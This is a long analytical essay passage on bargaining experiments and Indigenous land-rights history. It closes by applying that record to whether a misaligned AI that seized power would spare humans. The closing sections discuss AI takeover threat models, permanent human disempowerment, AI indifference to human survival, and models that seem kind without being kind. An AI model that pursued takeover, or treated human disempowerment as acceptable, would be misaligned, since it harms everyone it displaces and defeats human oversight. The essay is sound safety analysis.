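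### One proposer and three responders

The strongest contrary evidence comes from an experiment in Finland. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) put 256 students into fixed groups of four, each with one proposer and three responders, for 20 rounds. In each round the proposer divided 100 points and had to give every responder at least 10, so the total offer to the three responders was between 30 and 100. An equal split among all four players would have given the responders 75 in total.

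From the third round, responders in most groups could try to take the proposer's points away. Each could pay up to 10 points into a common pot, and a larger pot gave a better chance of success, up to 95 per cent. If the attempt succeeded, the proposer earned nothing that round. Responders kept only the points they had not paid in, whether or not the attempt worked. In the easy condition, a small pot gave good odds. In the hard condition, success was likely only if all three responders paid in nearly everything they could. In the impossible condition, responders had no means of resisting.

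| Resistance | Groups | Mean offer, round 2 | Mean offer, round 3 | Overall mean offer | Successful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 38% |
| Medium | 12 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 62.6 | 16% |
| Hard | 16 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 2% |
| Impossible | 16 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 51.2 | none |

Proposers shared more when resistance was easier. They adjusted their offers as soon as they learned the rules, and rejections had little further effect. When resistance was impossible, generosity did not return, and each responder got about 17 points while the proposer kept 49.

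The threat of easy resistance probably raised offers by less than the overall averages suggest. In round 2, before anyone had heard about resistance, proposers in the groups where it would later be easy were already offering almost 10 points more than those in the groups where it would be impossible. Gordon and Puurtinen found that this early difference could be due to chance, but chance differences between proposers can persist for 20 rounds. Between rounds 2 and 3, offers rose by about 11 points in the easy condition and 3 in the impossible one, which suggests that the threat added roughly 9 points rather than the full 15.

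### Why the results might differ

The Finnish study could easily have missed a rise in generosity of several points at zero power. Offers were about 1 point lower in the impossible condition than in the hard condition, but each condition had only 16 proposers, and their offers varied widely, so the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way.

The two studies also gave weak recipients different kinds of power. At a factor of 0.9, one recipient could always destroy a tenth of the allocator's share. Three responders in the hard condition could take everything from the proposer, but they seldom managed it. The proposer still had some reason to be careful, so the hard condition may be a poor match for the nearly powerless recipients whom allocators treated worst in the other experiments.

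The number of recipients also matters. Someone who would give half to one person may give half to three people without thinking much about how small each share is. Gordon and Puurtinen cite other research in which people became more selfish as the group of subordinates grew. Responders in their own experiment also had a guaranteed 10 points a round, so no proposer could leave them with nothing. If people feel responsible mainly for someone who depends on them completely, having several recipients and guaranteeing them points would both weaken that feeling. Indigenous policy resembles the Finnish design in having many recipients, since government officials make decisions about thousands of people they will never meet.

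Gordon and Puurtinen asked proposers afterwards whether it had been their role to ensure fairness. Proposers agreed more when resistance was easy than when it was hard. This fits poorly with the idea that weakness brings out responsibility, because proposers seem to have felt more of a duty to people who could more easily hurt them. But the analysis left out the condition in which resistance was impossible, where Handgraaf and colleagues would expect the sense of duty to return.

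### Power felt as a responsibility

Studies outside bargaining have also had mixed results on how power affects people. In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), pairs of people told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a higher sense of their own power felt less distress and compassion. In other experiments, power made people share more fairly or pay closer attention to individuals.

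Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues (2022) offer one way to reconcile these findings in *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility*. They argue that people with the same amount of power can experience it as freedom to do what they want or as an obligation to take care of things that nobody else can. A bank manager might see control over a client's pension fund either way. The same person can move between the two views, but they think people in Western societies probably see power as an opportunity by default. If so, the generosity shown to the completely powerless is less typical of powerful people than the bargaining that came before it, and may need something in the situation to prompt it.

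A sense of responsibility also has a different effect when the gift is money. In a bargaining game the recipient can spend the chips on anything, so a more responsible allocator leaves the recipient better off. The reformers who promoted allotment also felt responsible for Indians, and they used the government's power to decide how Indians should own land. A fairer test would let the allocator choose between handing over the money and deciding what the recipient may do with it, since that kind of control caused the damage in most of the colonial cases.

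### Who owned the chips

Money in these games usually belongs to nobody until the players divide it, whereas Indigenous people already held the land that settlers wanted. Leliveld tested whether it matters who holds the money at the start. Students at Leiden played an ultimatum game illustrated by a picture of two people at a table with 100 chips on it. The allocator decided how many chips to give if they lay on the allocator's side, or how many to take if they lay on the recipient's side. Both versions allowed the same outcomes, and every recipient could veto the division.

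Allocators left recipients with 64 chips when they had to take chips from them and 49 when they had to give chips to them. Each chip was again worth twice as much to the allocator, so allocators proposed to keep about twice as much money as the recipient would get in the giving version, and nearly the same amount in the taking version. People may have been reluctant to harm someone by taking what seemed to be theirs, or they may have disliked losing chips that seemed to be their own. The first experiment can't separate these motives, and fear of an angry veto could also have contributed.

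This may help explain why recognition is harder after several generations of settlement. It took very little to make people feel that they owned the chips, even though the chips were only a picture on a screen. If voters have come to think of the land as theirs, returning it feels like giving away their own property, even when their ancestors took it from somebody else. New Zealanders reacted somewhat in this way to the foreshore ruling.

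Leliveld also cites a study of dictator games in which one of the players had earned the money beforehand. Dictators gave more when the recipient had earned it and less when they had earned it themselves. The recipients were completely powerless in both cases, so the larger gifts must have come from respect for a claim they could not enforce. Hume thought creatures who could not make us feel their resentment would hold property only by our permission, but the dictators evidently gave some weight to a powerless person's property.

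### Pity for groups that do not compete

In 2002, Susan Fiske and three colleagues studied what people believe about other groups, which experiments on bargaining between two strangers leave out. They asked Americans how society viewed various groups and found that most stereotypes varied in how warm and how competent the group seemed. They called this the stereotype content model. People generally rated a group as more competent if it had high status, and as less warm if they thought it competed with them. The researchers measured competition by asking, for example, whether giving resources to the group would take resources away from people like the respondent.

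People tend to pity low-status groups that do not seem to compete with them, such as the elderly and disabled people. They are more likely to feel contempt for low-status groups that do seem to compete, and Fiske and her colleagues found that people often saw welfare recipients this way. A poor and powerless group can therefore still fail to seem warm, because people may see it as a rival for public money.

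The model fits the change in attitudes to the Highlanders after Culloden fairly well, and it predicts that a group will seem less warm if it wins something valuable. Similarly, in the Wisconsin survey, opposition to Ojibwe fishing rights was strongest among people who saw Indians as competitors. The weaker group seems warmer only for as long as people think it isn't competing with them, so the model shouldn't be read as a theory of moral learning.

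In later work, Amy Cuddy, Fiske and Peter Glick found that people were inclined both to help the groups they pitied and to neglect them. People also tend to rate pitied groups low in competence, which makes it easy to pity a group while making decisions on its behalf. A government that pities an Indigenous people may give it food and schools but still refuse it a court. However, these surveys measure stereotypes and what people say they would do, and they mostly show correlations between the two.

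### From students to nations

Very little money was at stake in any of these experiments. The Leiden students who played the delta game divided 10 guilders, about four US dollars, and every student received the same payment whatever they had offered. The Finnish students took home an average of €14.10, including €5 for turning up. If concern affects behaviour mainly when acting on it requires little sacrifice, as some of the research on environmental choices suggests, students may be much more generous with a few euros than voters would be when a farm or a mine is at stake.

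The participants were anonymous strangers, and the experimenters assigned them power at random. Settlers usually believed they had earned what they held, and many believed that the people they took it from were inferior. Dictator games with earned money and research on stereotypes suggest that both beliefs would lower offers. Offers also vary between cultures. Van Dijk and colleagues note that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon make lower ultimatum offers than people in Western countries, so results from Dutch and Finnish students may not apply even to individuals elsewhere.

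A government's treatment of a weak group can depend on which citizens organize, not just on the average of what citizens offer in experiments. A well-organized prosocial minority, as in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, might win the group better treatment than a whole country of mildly kind people who never organize.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over outside the experiments than its size. Even with the cost held constant, many people gave less to someone who could do less to them. Weakness alone can therefore lower what people offer, which makes it harder to blame the worsening of American treaties entirely on rising demand for land. It is less certain that people become generous again when the recipient has no power, because Gordon and Puurtinen did not find this. If countries behaved like Handgraaf's allocators, allotment should have ended soon after 1890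 rather than in 1934. But no allocator in these games had to answer to other people who wanted the recipient's chips, as the American government had to answer to settlers who wanted Native land.

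## Recognition as something Indigenous peoples won

The recipients in these experiments could at most reject an offer or pay to punish it. Outside the laboratory, people who can no longer fight may still be able to sue, vote, march, talk to reporters or take a complaint abroad. If they won recognition in these ways, "generosity" is the wrong word, because generous people give what they could have kept. Someone who pays a debt after losing in court, or because he expects to lose, is not being generous.

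Kymlicka (2002), in *Multiculturalism and minority rights*, writes that minorities used to ask rulers for privileges, often in return for loyal service. He thinks the human rights movement after 1948 changed this, and that minorities now demand equality as a right, "not as a favour or charity". In some places the change came much earlier. In the late 1880s David Mackay, a Nisga'a man, told a commission in British Columbia that his people disliked hearing the government offer to give them land, and asked, "How can they give it when it is our own?"

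The Nisga'a argued for recognition in the 1880s and got a treaty more than a century later. For most of that time, they had no way to impose serious consequences on governments that refused.

### From *Calder* to Canada's constitution

Nisga'a chiefs travelled to Victoria in 1887 to ask for a treaty, and the premier turned them away. In 1913 the Nisga'a petitioned the Privy Council in London, which never heard the case. In 1927 Canada's Parliament made it an offence to raise money for a land claim without official permission, and kept the ban until 1951. Most First Nations people in British Columbia could not vote in provincial elections until 1949. That year Frank Calder, a Nisga'a, won a seat in the legislature, and later became the first president of the Nisga'a Tribal Council.

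According to Salomons's *Calder Case*, Calder and other elders sued the province in 1967, arguing that no treaty or law had ever ended Nisga'a title to their land. The provincial courts rejected the claim. Appealing to the Supreme Court of Canada was a risk for all Aboriginal peoples who hoped to have their title recognized, because a clear defeat would have counted against them too.

The federal government meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. Its 1969 White Paper proposed to abolish the Indian Act and treaty rights so that Indigenous people would have the same legal status as other Canadians. The plan resembled the American policy of termination. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said that no society could be built on historical might-have-beens. First Nations leaders across the country organized against the plan, and the government withdrew it.

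In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Calder v. Attorney-General of British Columbia* (1973), six of the seven judges who heard the appeal agreed that Nisga'a title had once existed. Three of those six thought it had survived, and three thought colonial rule had ended it. The seventh judge dismissed the case because the Nisga'a had not obtained the province's permission to sue it, so the Nisga'a lost.

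Canada had not negotiated a treaty for about half a century, but by August the federal government had announced a policy for settling claims based on Aboriginal title, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Calder Case*. The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs' note *Calder vs. A-G recognizes land rights based on aboriginal title (SCC)* credits the ruling with this change and with a second process for claims about reserve lands. Negotiations with the Nisga'a began in 1976. British Columbia refused to acknowledge Aboriginal title until 1990, and the parties completed the treaty in 1998.

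The tied judgment made further refusal risky, although it did not order the government to do anything. One more judge could have settled the question in favour of First Nations, and companies and governments were planning large projects on land that no treaty covered. In November 1973 a Quebec judge ordered work to stop on a huge hydroelectric scheme near James Bay because of Cree and Inuit claims. A higher court lifted the order within days, but two years later Quebec signed a land agreement with both peoples. Trudeau's minority government also needed votes from other parties. Knowledge Network's *The Calder Case* concludes that the ruling made the White Paper's position untenable.

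Aboriginal rights were added to the constitution nearly a decade later. In October 1980 Trudeau proposed to bring the constitution fully under Canadian control, which required one last act of the British Parliament. His draft did not affirm Aboriginal rights. The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs chartered trains that carried several hundred protesters from Vancouver to Ottawa. Indigenous groups also sent delegations to the United Nations and lobbied members of the British Parliament, who had no stake in Canadian land and could delay the bill.

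In January 1981 the government agreed to a clause recognizing Aboriginal and treaty rights. That November Trudeau and nine provincial premiers dropped it from their deal on the constitution. After more protests they put it back but added the word "existing", which some premiers hoped would limit it. Many First Nations leaders still opposed the result and boycotted the celebrations in April 1982.

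The governments that granted section 35 had earlier taken it out as soon as they thought they could, so it is hard to call it a gift. But they probably did not expect it to require much of them. Nobody knew in 1982 which rights still existed, and a premier could hope there were few. The Supreme Court first gave the clause real force in 1990. Pressure best explains why Aboriginal rights got into the constitution, and the vague wording helps explain why the premiers gave way.

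### The Māori land march and the Waitangi Tribunal

By 1975 Māori held roughly 5 per cent of New Zealand's land. A 1967 law had made it easier for officials to convert Māori land to ordinary title and buy out small shares in it, and many Māori called this the last land grab. In September 1975 Whina Cooper, who was 79, led a march from the far north to protest against further losses. The march covered about 1,000 kilometres, and around 5,000 people reached Parliament on 13 October with a petition that some 60,000 had signed.

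Parliament passed the law creating the Waitangi Tribunal three days before the marchers arrived. Matiu Rata, a Māori member of parliament who was minister of Māori affairs, had introduced the bill in 1974. Young activists had been putting pressure on the government by protesting about the treaty since about 1970, but Rata's position in the cabinet probably mattered more than the march did. The new Tribunal could not yet investigate the older losses that had caused most of the anger.

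The march had more influence on later events. In January 1977 Joe Hawke, who had marched, led an occupation of Bastion Point in Auckland, where the government planned to sell former Ngāti Whātua land for expensive housing. The occupiers stayed for 506 days, until hundreds of police removed them and arrested 222 people. In 1983 the Tribunal published a report on the pollution of Māori fishing reefs in Taranaki. The government rejected the report's main recommendation, then reversed its decision when the public supported the Tribunal. Early in 1984 several thousand people marched to Waitangi, where chiefs had first signed the treaty. Labour won office that July after promising to let the Tribunal hear claims going back to 1840, and Parliament passed the change in December 1985.

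No court had ordered the government to remove the date limit. Labour held 56 of the 95 seats in parliament, so it would have had a majority even without the four Māori seats. It did have some reason to worry about those seats, because Rata had left the party and founded a rival one. The occupations and marches made the date limit a political issue, but they don't fully explain why a government with a safe majority removed it. Some ministers were probably persuaded. They also knew that the Tribunal could only recommend redress, so the government would still decide what to pay.

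### The declaration that four states opposed

Indigenous people tried to use international pressure long before it worked. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) leader from Canada, went to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear his people's complaint against the Canadian government. Canada and Britain kept it off the agenda. From 1982 Indigenous delegates took part in a United Nations working group that drafted a declaration on their rights.

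The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it. They objected mainly to the articles on land that Indigenous peoples had traditionally owned and on seeking their consent to laws and projects.

The vote fits fairly well with the explanation that governments grant recognition when they have little to lose. Some governments that voted for the declaration said they had no Indigenous peoples, or that everyone in their country was Indigenous, so they expected to give up nothing. The four that voted against it already faced large land claims in their own courts. But Bolivia, which has a very large Indigenous population, voted in favour and made the declaration part of its own law within two months. Its government had much to give up,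 but Indigenous people there also had a lot of political power. They had helped to elect the president, Evo Morales, who was Aymara.

In *The rise and fall of multiculturalism*, Kymlicka treats the declaration as a sign that the trend towards Indigenous rights remained "fully in place" across the Western democracies. That was too optimistic about 2007, when four of these democracies voted against it, but all four later changed their position, Australia in 2009 and the others in 2010. New Zealand's government needed to keep the Māori Party's support, and Australia and the United States had changed governments since the vote. But Canada's prime minister was still Stephen Harper, who had opposed the declaration in 2007.

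All four countries stressed that the declaration was not legally binding. They had found a way to endorse it that seemed to require little of them, which fits the explanation that states are generous when generosity requires little. But they looked for one mainly because of pressure and changes of government. In British Columbia, a similar assurance lasted only until the *Gitxaała* ruling.

### Fanon and Coulthard on recognition

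The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, who was born in the French colony of Martinique, thought it mattered a great deal whether people had to fight for recognition. He was responding to Hegel, who described two people who each want the other to acknowledge them as free. They fight, and the loser becomes the winner's slave. The master finds that recognition from a slave is worth little, while the slave gains a sense of independence through work. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Fanon objected that the colonial master did not want recognition from his slaves at all: "What he wants from the slave is not recognition but work" (quoted by rabble.ca).

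Fanon also argued that France had freed its slaves without their having to fight. He thought their legal position had changed, but because they had not won their freedom themselves, they still measured themselves by white people's values. The historical claim is doubtful. France decided to abolish slavery in the spring of 1848, but slaves in Martinique revolted that May, and the governor freed them before the official decree arrived. The psychological claim could still be true of people who believe that someone else gave them their freedom.

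Section 35 and the extension of the Waitangi Tribunal's powers meet Fanon's standard fairly well, since Indigenous people spent years fighting for both. Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political scientist, thinks that recognition can leave colonial rule in place even when Indigenous people have fought for it. He writes that most of what Canada calls recognition consists of the state delegating land, money and political power to Indigenous communities through land claims and self-government agreements. In *Subjects of Empire*, Coulthard (2007) argues that this approach "promises to reproduce the very configurations of colonial power" that Indigenous people had hoped to escape.

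In an argument he extends in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), Coulthard says that Canada wants secure access to land, and that openly excluding or assimilating Indigenous people became too difficult after the resistance to the White Paper. So it began to negotiate, but on its own terms. In his account, Indigenous leaders have to describe their claims in ways that officials and courts accept to get an agreement, and over time some of them come to see these limits as natural. In *Interview with Glen Coulthard*, he says that the state manages dissent through recognition and turns to force if that fails.

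The terms of the main concessions support him:

| Concession | What the state kept |
|---|---|
| Canada's claims policy, 1973 | The choice of which claims to negotiate; usually a surrender of all other title in return |
| Section 35, 1982 | Power to override the rights if it can justify this to a court |
| Waitangi Tribunal's historical powers, 1985 | The final decision on most redress; from 1993, a ban on most recommendations to return private land |
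| Endorsement of the UN declaration, 2009–10 | The position that it was not legally binding |

All four concessions left the state to decide how much to recognize. This also weakens them as evidence of moral learning, because a government that fully accepted a people's claim to land would not insist on being the judge of that claim. A defender of the state could answer that someone has to settle competing claims, and that courts have often ruled against the governments that appointed their judges.

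Coulthard's theory is hard to test because it can explain both the refusal of a claim and the granting of one as colonial power, the second in a subtler form. A fair test would be whether recognition ever reduces the state's control of land. The title that the Tsilhqot'in won in 2014 did, since governments now generally need their consent, or a strong justification, to use that land. The political backlash in British Columbia also suggests that many voters think recognition has real consequences.

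His recommendations depend less on the theory. The book's conclusion, *Lessons from Idle No More*, is named after a wave of Indigenous protests in Canada in 2012 and 2013. In it he defends direct action such as blockades and argues that the state has often responded by offering negotiations. The events of 1990 support this argument. That summer Mohawks at Oka, near Montreal, resisted the expansion of a golf course onto land they claimed, and faced police and then soldiers for 78 days. First Nations elsewhere blocked roads and railways. Later that year British Columbia agreed to discuss treaties, and in 1991 the federal government set up the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples.

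### When a state stops seeing a minority as a danger

The groups that put the most pressure on their governments often get less recognition than others, so pressure alone is not enough to win it. In *Canadian Pluralism in Comparative Perspective*, Kymlicka (2008) points to the Tamils in Sri Lanka and the Kurds in Turkey, whose well-organized movements asked for powers much like Quebec's. Both states risked civil war rather than grant them.

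Kymlicka argues in *Multicultural Odysseys* (2007) that states do not willingly share power with a minority they expect to help a foreign enemy. Before the Second World War, Italy, Denmark and Belgium feared that their German-speaking minorities would support a German invasion. NATO removed that danger, and the treatment of these minorities became an ordinary political question. He applies the same reasoning to Indigenous peoples, since Western states no longer have hostile neighbours whom those peoples could join. Once that fear has gone, three other things can take effect: growing numbers, a belief in equal rights, and a democracy in which a group that fails in parliament can turn to the courts, a regional government or opinion abroad.

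This helps explain why protest can succeed where armed resistance failed. In the rule w·b + p ≥ c, a minority that might join an enemy makes refusal dangerous, so p is high. But any power the state gives the minority could help that enemy, so c is high too. A lawsuit or a march raises p and changes c little. Suppose moral concern, w·b, is 1. A feared minority with a p of 4 and a c of 8 gets nothing, and neither does a harmless, silent one with a p of 0 and a c of 3. A harmless minority whose lawsuits and protests bring p to 3 succeeds, because 1 plus 3 is more than 3.

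The history of the settler states gives some support to the view that pressure and low threat can both be necessary. The United States began its termination policy more than sixty years after American Indians had lost the power to fight, so low threat was not enough. The Nisga'a posed no danger in 1887 or 1913, and governments ignored them until they could bring a serious lawsuit.

But states sometimes make concessions to groups that still threaten them, as Britain did in 1763 and the United States did in the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868. Kymlicka describes a similar pattern in post-communist Europe, where nearly all the states that accepted self-government for a minority region did so only when they could not defeat the minority by force. Kymlicka's condition of low threat, like the hypothesis about rivals, should therefore be limited to recognition that a state could safely have refused.

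He adds a second condition, that the state trusts the minority to respect the rights of everyone it governs. He thinks this matters less for Indigenous peoples because they rarely govern outsiders. The American Supreme Court's refusal in *Oliphant* to let tribes prosecute non-Indians fits this quite well, since prosecuting them would have meant governing outsiders.

The political scientist Gwendolyn Sasse doubts that security and justice are as neatly opposed as Kymlicka suggests. In *Kymlicka's odyssey*, Sasse (2008) points out that European institutions took up minority rights in the early 1990s because they feared more wars like those in Yugoslavia. She also attributes eastern Europe's dislike of self-governing regions more to the collapse of the communist federations than to fear of disloyal minorities. Oka fits her view better than Kymlicka's, because Canada sent in the army, an extreme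 step for a democracy, and then set up a commission.

Towns (2009), in her review of *Multicultural Odysseys*, thinks Kymlicka assumes too readily that good policies begin in the liberal West, and points out that Western governments have supported regimes that oppressed minorities elsewhere. His comparison also doesn't separate security from other possible causes of better treatment of minorities. The countries that felt safe after 1945 were mostly rich and democratic too, and they were hearing the same arguments about human rights.

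### Whether pressure can teach

Politicians who give way to a lawsuit may come to believe that doing so was right. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in a 2014 lecture on the abolition of slavery that this is a normal way for powerful people to learn. People who benefit from an arrangement tend to justify it, and they usually find more justifications when they think harder about it in private. They are more likely to notice their error when the people they have wronged, or those people's allies, challenge them in public and make them answer.

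Her opening example is John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". He was deeply religious and captained slave ships without moral scruples. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on this with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. By then he had known the facts about slavery for more than thirty years, probably better than most of the campaigners.

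Another lecture by Anderson, *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected by a principle can take part in testing it. After emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people disputed planters' and officials' ideas of what free labour meant, and this changed how other people understood freedom. The Friends of the Indian were not corrected in this way, because allotment did not need the consent of the people whose land it divided.

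*Calder* looks like a small example of what Anderson describes. The chief justice of the provincial appeal court had called the nineteenth-century Nisga'a a very primitive people with no notion of private property like that of Europeans. Justice Emmett Hall, one of the three Supreme Court judges who found that Nisga'a title survived, replied that this description judged them by the prejudices of an earlier age. He relied on evidence about how the Nisga'a had owned and divided their land. Without the lawsuit, no judge would have had to read that evidence. After the ruling, Trudeau also conceded that Indigenous people might have more rights than he had thought, though he may only have changed his mind about the law.

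If Anderson is right, pressure in one decade can raise w in the next, and pressure and moral learning are harder to treat as rival explanations. But pressure doesn't always lead to moral learning. Ojibwe fishers in Wisconsin pressed their claim in court and on the lakes, and many white residents responded by seeing them as competitors. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge, unlike an angry crowd at a boat landing, has to give reasons and answer the other side's evidence.

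It is also hard to show that a change of view was learning. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we could know that the world learned something when it turned against slavery, without assuming that our present beliefs are right. A more modest test for recognition is whether people keep supporting a concession once those who forced it have less power over them. New Zealand's National Party, which depended much less than Labour on Māori votes, took office in 1990 and could have tried to close the Tribunal to historical claims, but instead it negotiated the first large treaty settlements. That is some evidence of learning, although Māori were still occupying land and winning court cases at the time.

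## What the record implies for humans facing a more powerful AI

Māori and the Nisga'a could press their claims because enough of them had survived and they lived among other humans whose governments usually obeyed courts. Humans who lost control of the world to a much more powerful AI might have neither advantage.

People who worry about this mostly have misaligned AI in mind, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In an AI takeover, such systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of humans. Some researchers who take that possibility seriously still expect many humans to live through it. They argue that an AI with vast resources could keep humans alive for a tiny share of them, so slight concern would be enough. This is the idea of cheap kindness, and colonial history seems to support it:

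1. Victors have treated the people they defeated kindly once kindness had become cheap.
2. Keeping humans alive would be cheap for an AI that had won.
3. The AI would care about humans at least slightly.
4. Humans would survive until the rivalry was over.

The first premise, that powerful groups treat weaker ones kindly when it requires little sacrifice, often held, but not reliably. Congress stopped breaking up reservations in 1934, when few voters still wanted the land. But Congress also ended federal recognition of Southern Paiute bands that had almost nothing to take, and Australians voted down an Indigenous advisory body that would have had no power over laws or money.

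The record also leaves out peoples who did not last long enough to receive anything. The Beothuk of Newfoundland lost the coast, and with it much of their food, to European fishermen and settlers. In 1827 colonists founded the Boeothick Institution to contact and help them. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in St John's two years later. Studies of late recognition mostly cover survivors, which makes the first premise look truer than it is.

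### What it would cost to spare humans

An AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would build factories, power plants and spacecraft very quickly, which could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much such an AI would lose by avoiding this. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Nearly all the resources it could ever use are in other galaxies and would still be available a month later, so he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on computers, might use about a trillionth.

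No concession in the colonial record was as small, relative to what the giver had, as a billionth of an AI's eventual wealth. The Indian Claims Commission's awards came to about 0.03 per cent of one year's American output, a share 300,000 times as large. The comparison is loose, because it sets one year's income against everything an AI might ever own, but it supports the second premise.

Greenblatt also describes cases in which the premise fails. An impatient AI might care a great deal about losing a month. If several AIs were racing for resources, one that slowed down to protect humans would lose much of its share to the others. American settlers were in a similar position, since if one farmer left Cherokee land alone, another would probably have taken it. An AI might also care very slightly about humans but never act on it, just as people and organizations often neglect their smallest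 priorities.

In the rule w·b + p ≥ c, suppose the AI's total resources are worth 1 to it. After a complete takeover, humans can't punish the AI, so p is 0, and c, the value of what the AI gives up by sparing them, is less than a billionth. The AI spares humans if w·b, its concern for them, is at least c. If w is exactly 0, the AI spares them only if c is also 0. Most of the dispute over whether an AI would be kind when it gives up so little is therefore about whether w would be 0.

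### Whether an AI would care at all

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he answers people who think an indifferent AI would have no reason to harm anyone. He points out that living things contain energy, and that Earth would freeze if an AI collected all the sun's light. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might endanger the first. Cars made most horses useless, and the horses that remain are alive largely because some people like them. Soares thinks that getting an AI to like humans even a little would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is to give AI the goals its makers intend.

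Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied in the comments. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against humans would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so he doesn't see how anyone can be confident that none of them would favour the civilization that built it.

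Soares conceded that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but he thought it might then build an improved version of humanity and let the original die. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI would care about the people who actually exist, and less about whether it would care at all. Allotment gives Soares's worry some support, because Senator Dawes and his friends cared about Indians, but mainly about the self-supporting farmers they hoped Indians would become.

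In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks a cruder argument, made by some enthusiasts for faster AI development, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. Yudkowsky calculates that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and notes that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it, since he would also have to want to.

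This defeats the argument from size, but it does not refute Christiano, who argued that an AI might want to keep humans alive. Yudkowsky agrees that what matters is whether an AI would care. He adds that an AI that did care would not need a large solar system to keep humans alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

We have very little evidence about how likely a more powerful AI would be to care even slightly about humans. Humans are the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has observed, and most of them care at least a little about the weak. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well. But a system can learn to seem kind without being kind. Evolution also shaped human sympathy before people could do much with their intelligence, whereas developers keep training an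 AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness interferes with the AI's tasks, further training may remove it.

Vladimir Nesov is more hopeful about survival. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that humans will probably live on in good conditions but lose control of nearly everything else, including about four billion galaxies that their descendants might have reached. He thinks training on human data could give an AI roughly the attitude toward humans that people would have toward a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

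Nesov also argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to exploit humans because it would not need anything they make. Farm animals, by contrast, suffer because people want what they produce, and conquerors mistreated many peoples for similar reasons. His argument is a good reason to expect less cruelty, but not to expect help. Nesov says his conclusion depends on the AI having some minimal concern, which is the third premise. One commenter replied that an AI that valued humans slightly less than Nesov supposes would let them die out. Another cited the treatment of Indigenous peoples as evidence that humans have a bad record of making small sacrifices for the weak, and doubted that an AI trained on human data would do better.

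### Intelligence and goals

Some people expect a superintelligence to work out what is right and do it. They could point out that several rich and technically advanced societies eventually recognized Indigenous rights. If advanced agents tend to arrive at good values, an AI might too, and faster.

The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at achieving goals, and it does not determine what those goals are. A chess program can become too strong for any human to beat and still not care whether its opponent enjoys the game. Similarly, an AI could understand ethics better than any philosopher and use that understanding only to predict what people will do.

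The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and a system trained on human writing may be much more likely to care about humans than the thesis alone suggests. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think anyone who fully understood a moral truth would be at least somewhat motivated to act on it.

Colonial history gives little support to philosophers who expect intelligent agents to converge on good values. American treaties with Native Americans became harsher while the country became richer and far more capable. Much of the later recognition required so little that people could have granted it without changing their values, so we would expect to see it whether or not intelligent agents converge on good ones.

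Even the best examples of moral learning, such as Britain's campaign against the slave trade, come from a single species. The people involved had inherited the same capacity for sympathy, and many had read the same scriptures. If a hundred countries became kinder, they would therefore count as closer to one observation than a hundred when we generalize from humans to other intelligent beings.

### Language models with power over someone else

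Experiments on today's language models provide more direct evidence. These models are AI systems that learn to produce text from huge collections of human writing. Researchers have had them play many of the same bargaining games as people.

In the dictator game, most AI models give far more than people do on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with ten wordings of the instructions, and most of the models usually split the money equally. Some often gave away more than half, and only one, Qwen, was noticeably more selfish than the others. But small changes in wording had odd effects. For example, Google's Gemini was far more generous when the instructions used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

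A model's generosity is also easy to reduce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that a small Llama model gave away 46.4 per cent by default and 22.1 per cent when the instructions described it as selfish. They also identified patterns of activity inside the model that differed between its generous and selfish answers. Strengthening the generous pattern moved its gifts towards an equal split, and reversing it moved them towards nothing. In a game about trusting another player with money, the model's average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent when they strengthened the pattern and fell to 2.8 per cent when they reversed it. Developers could perhaps use such methods to make a model kinder, but somebody else could use them to make it less kind.

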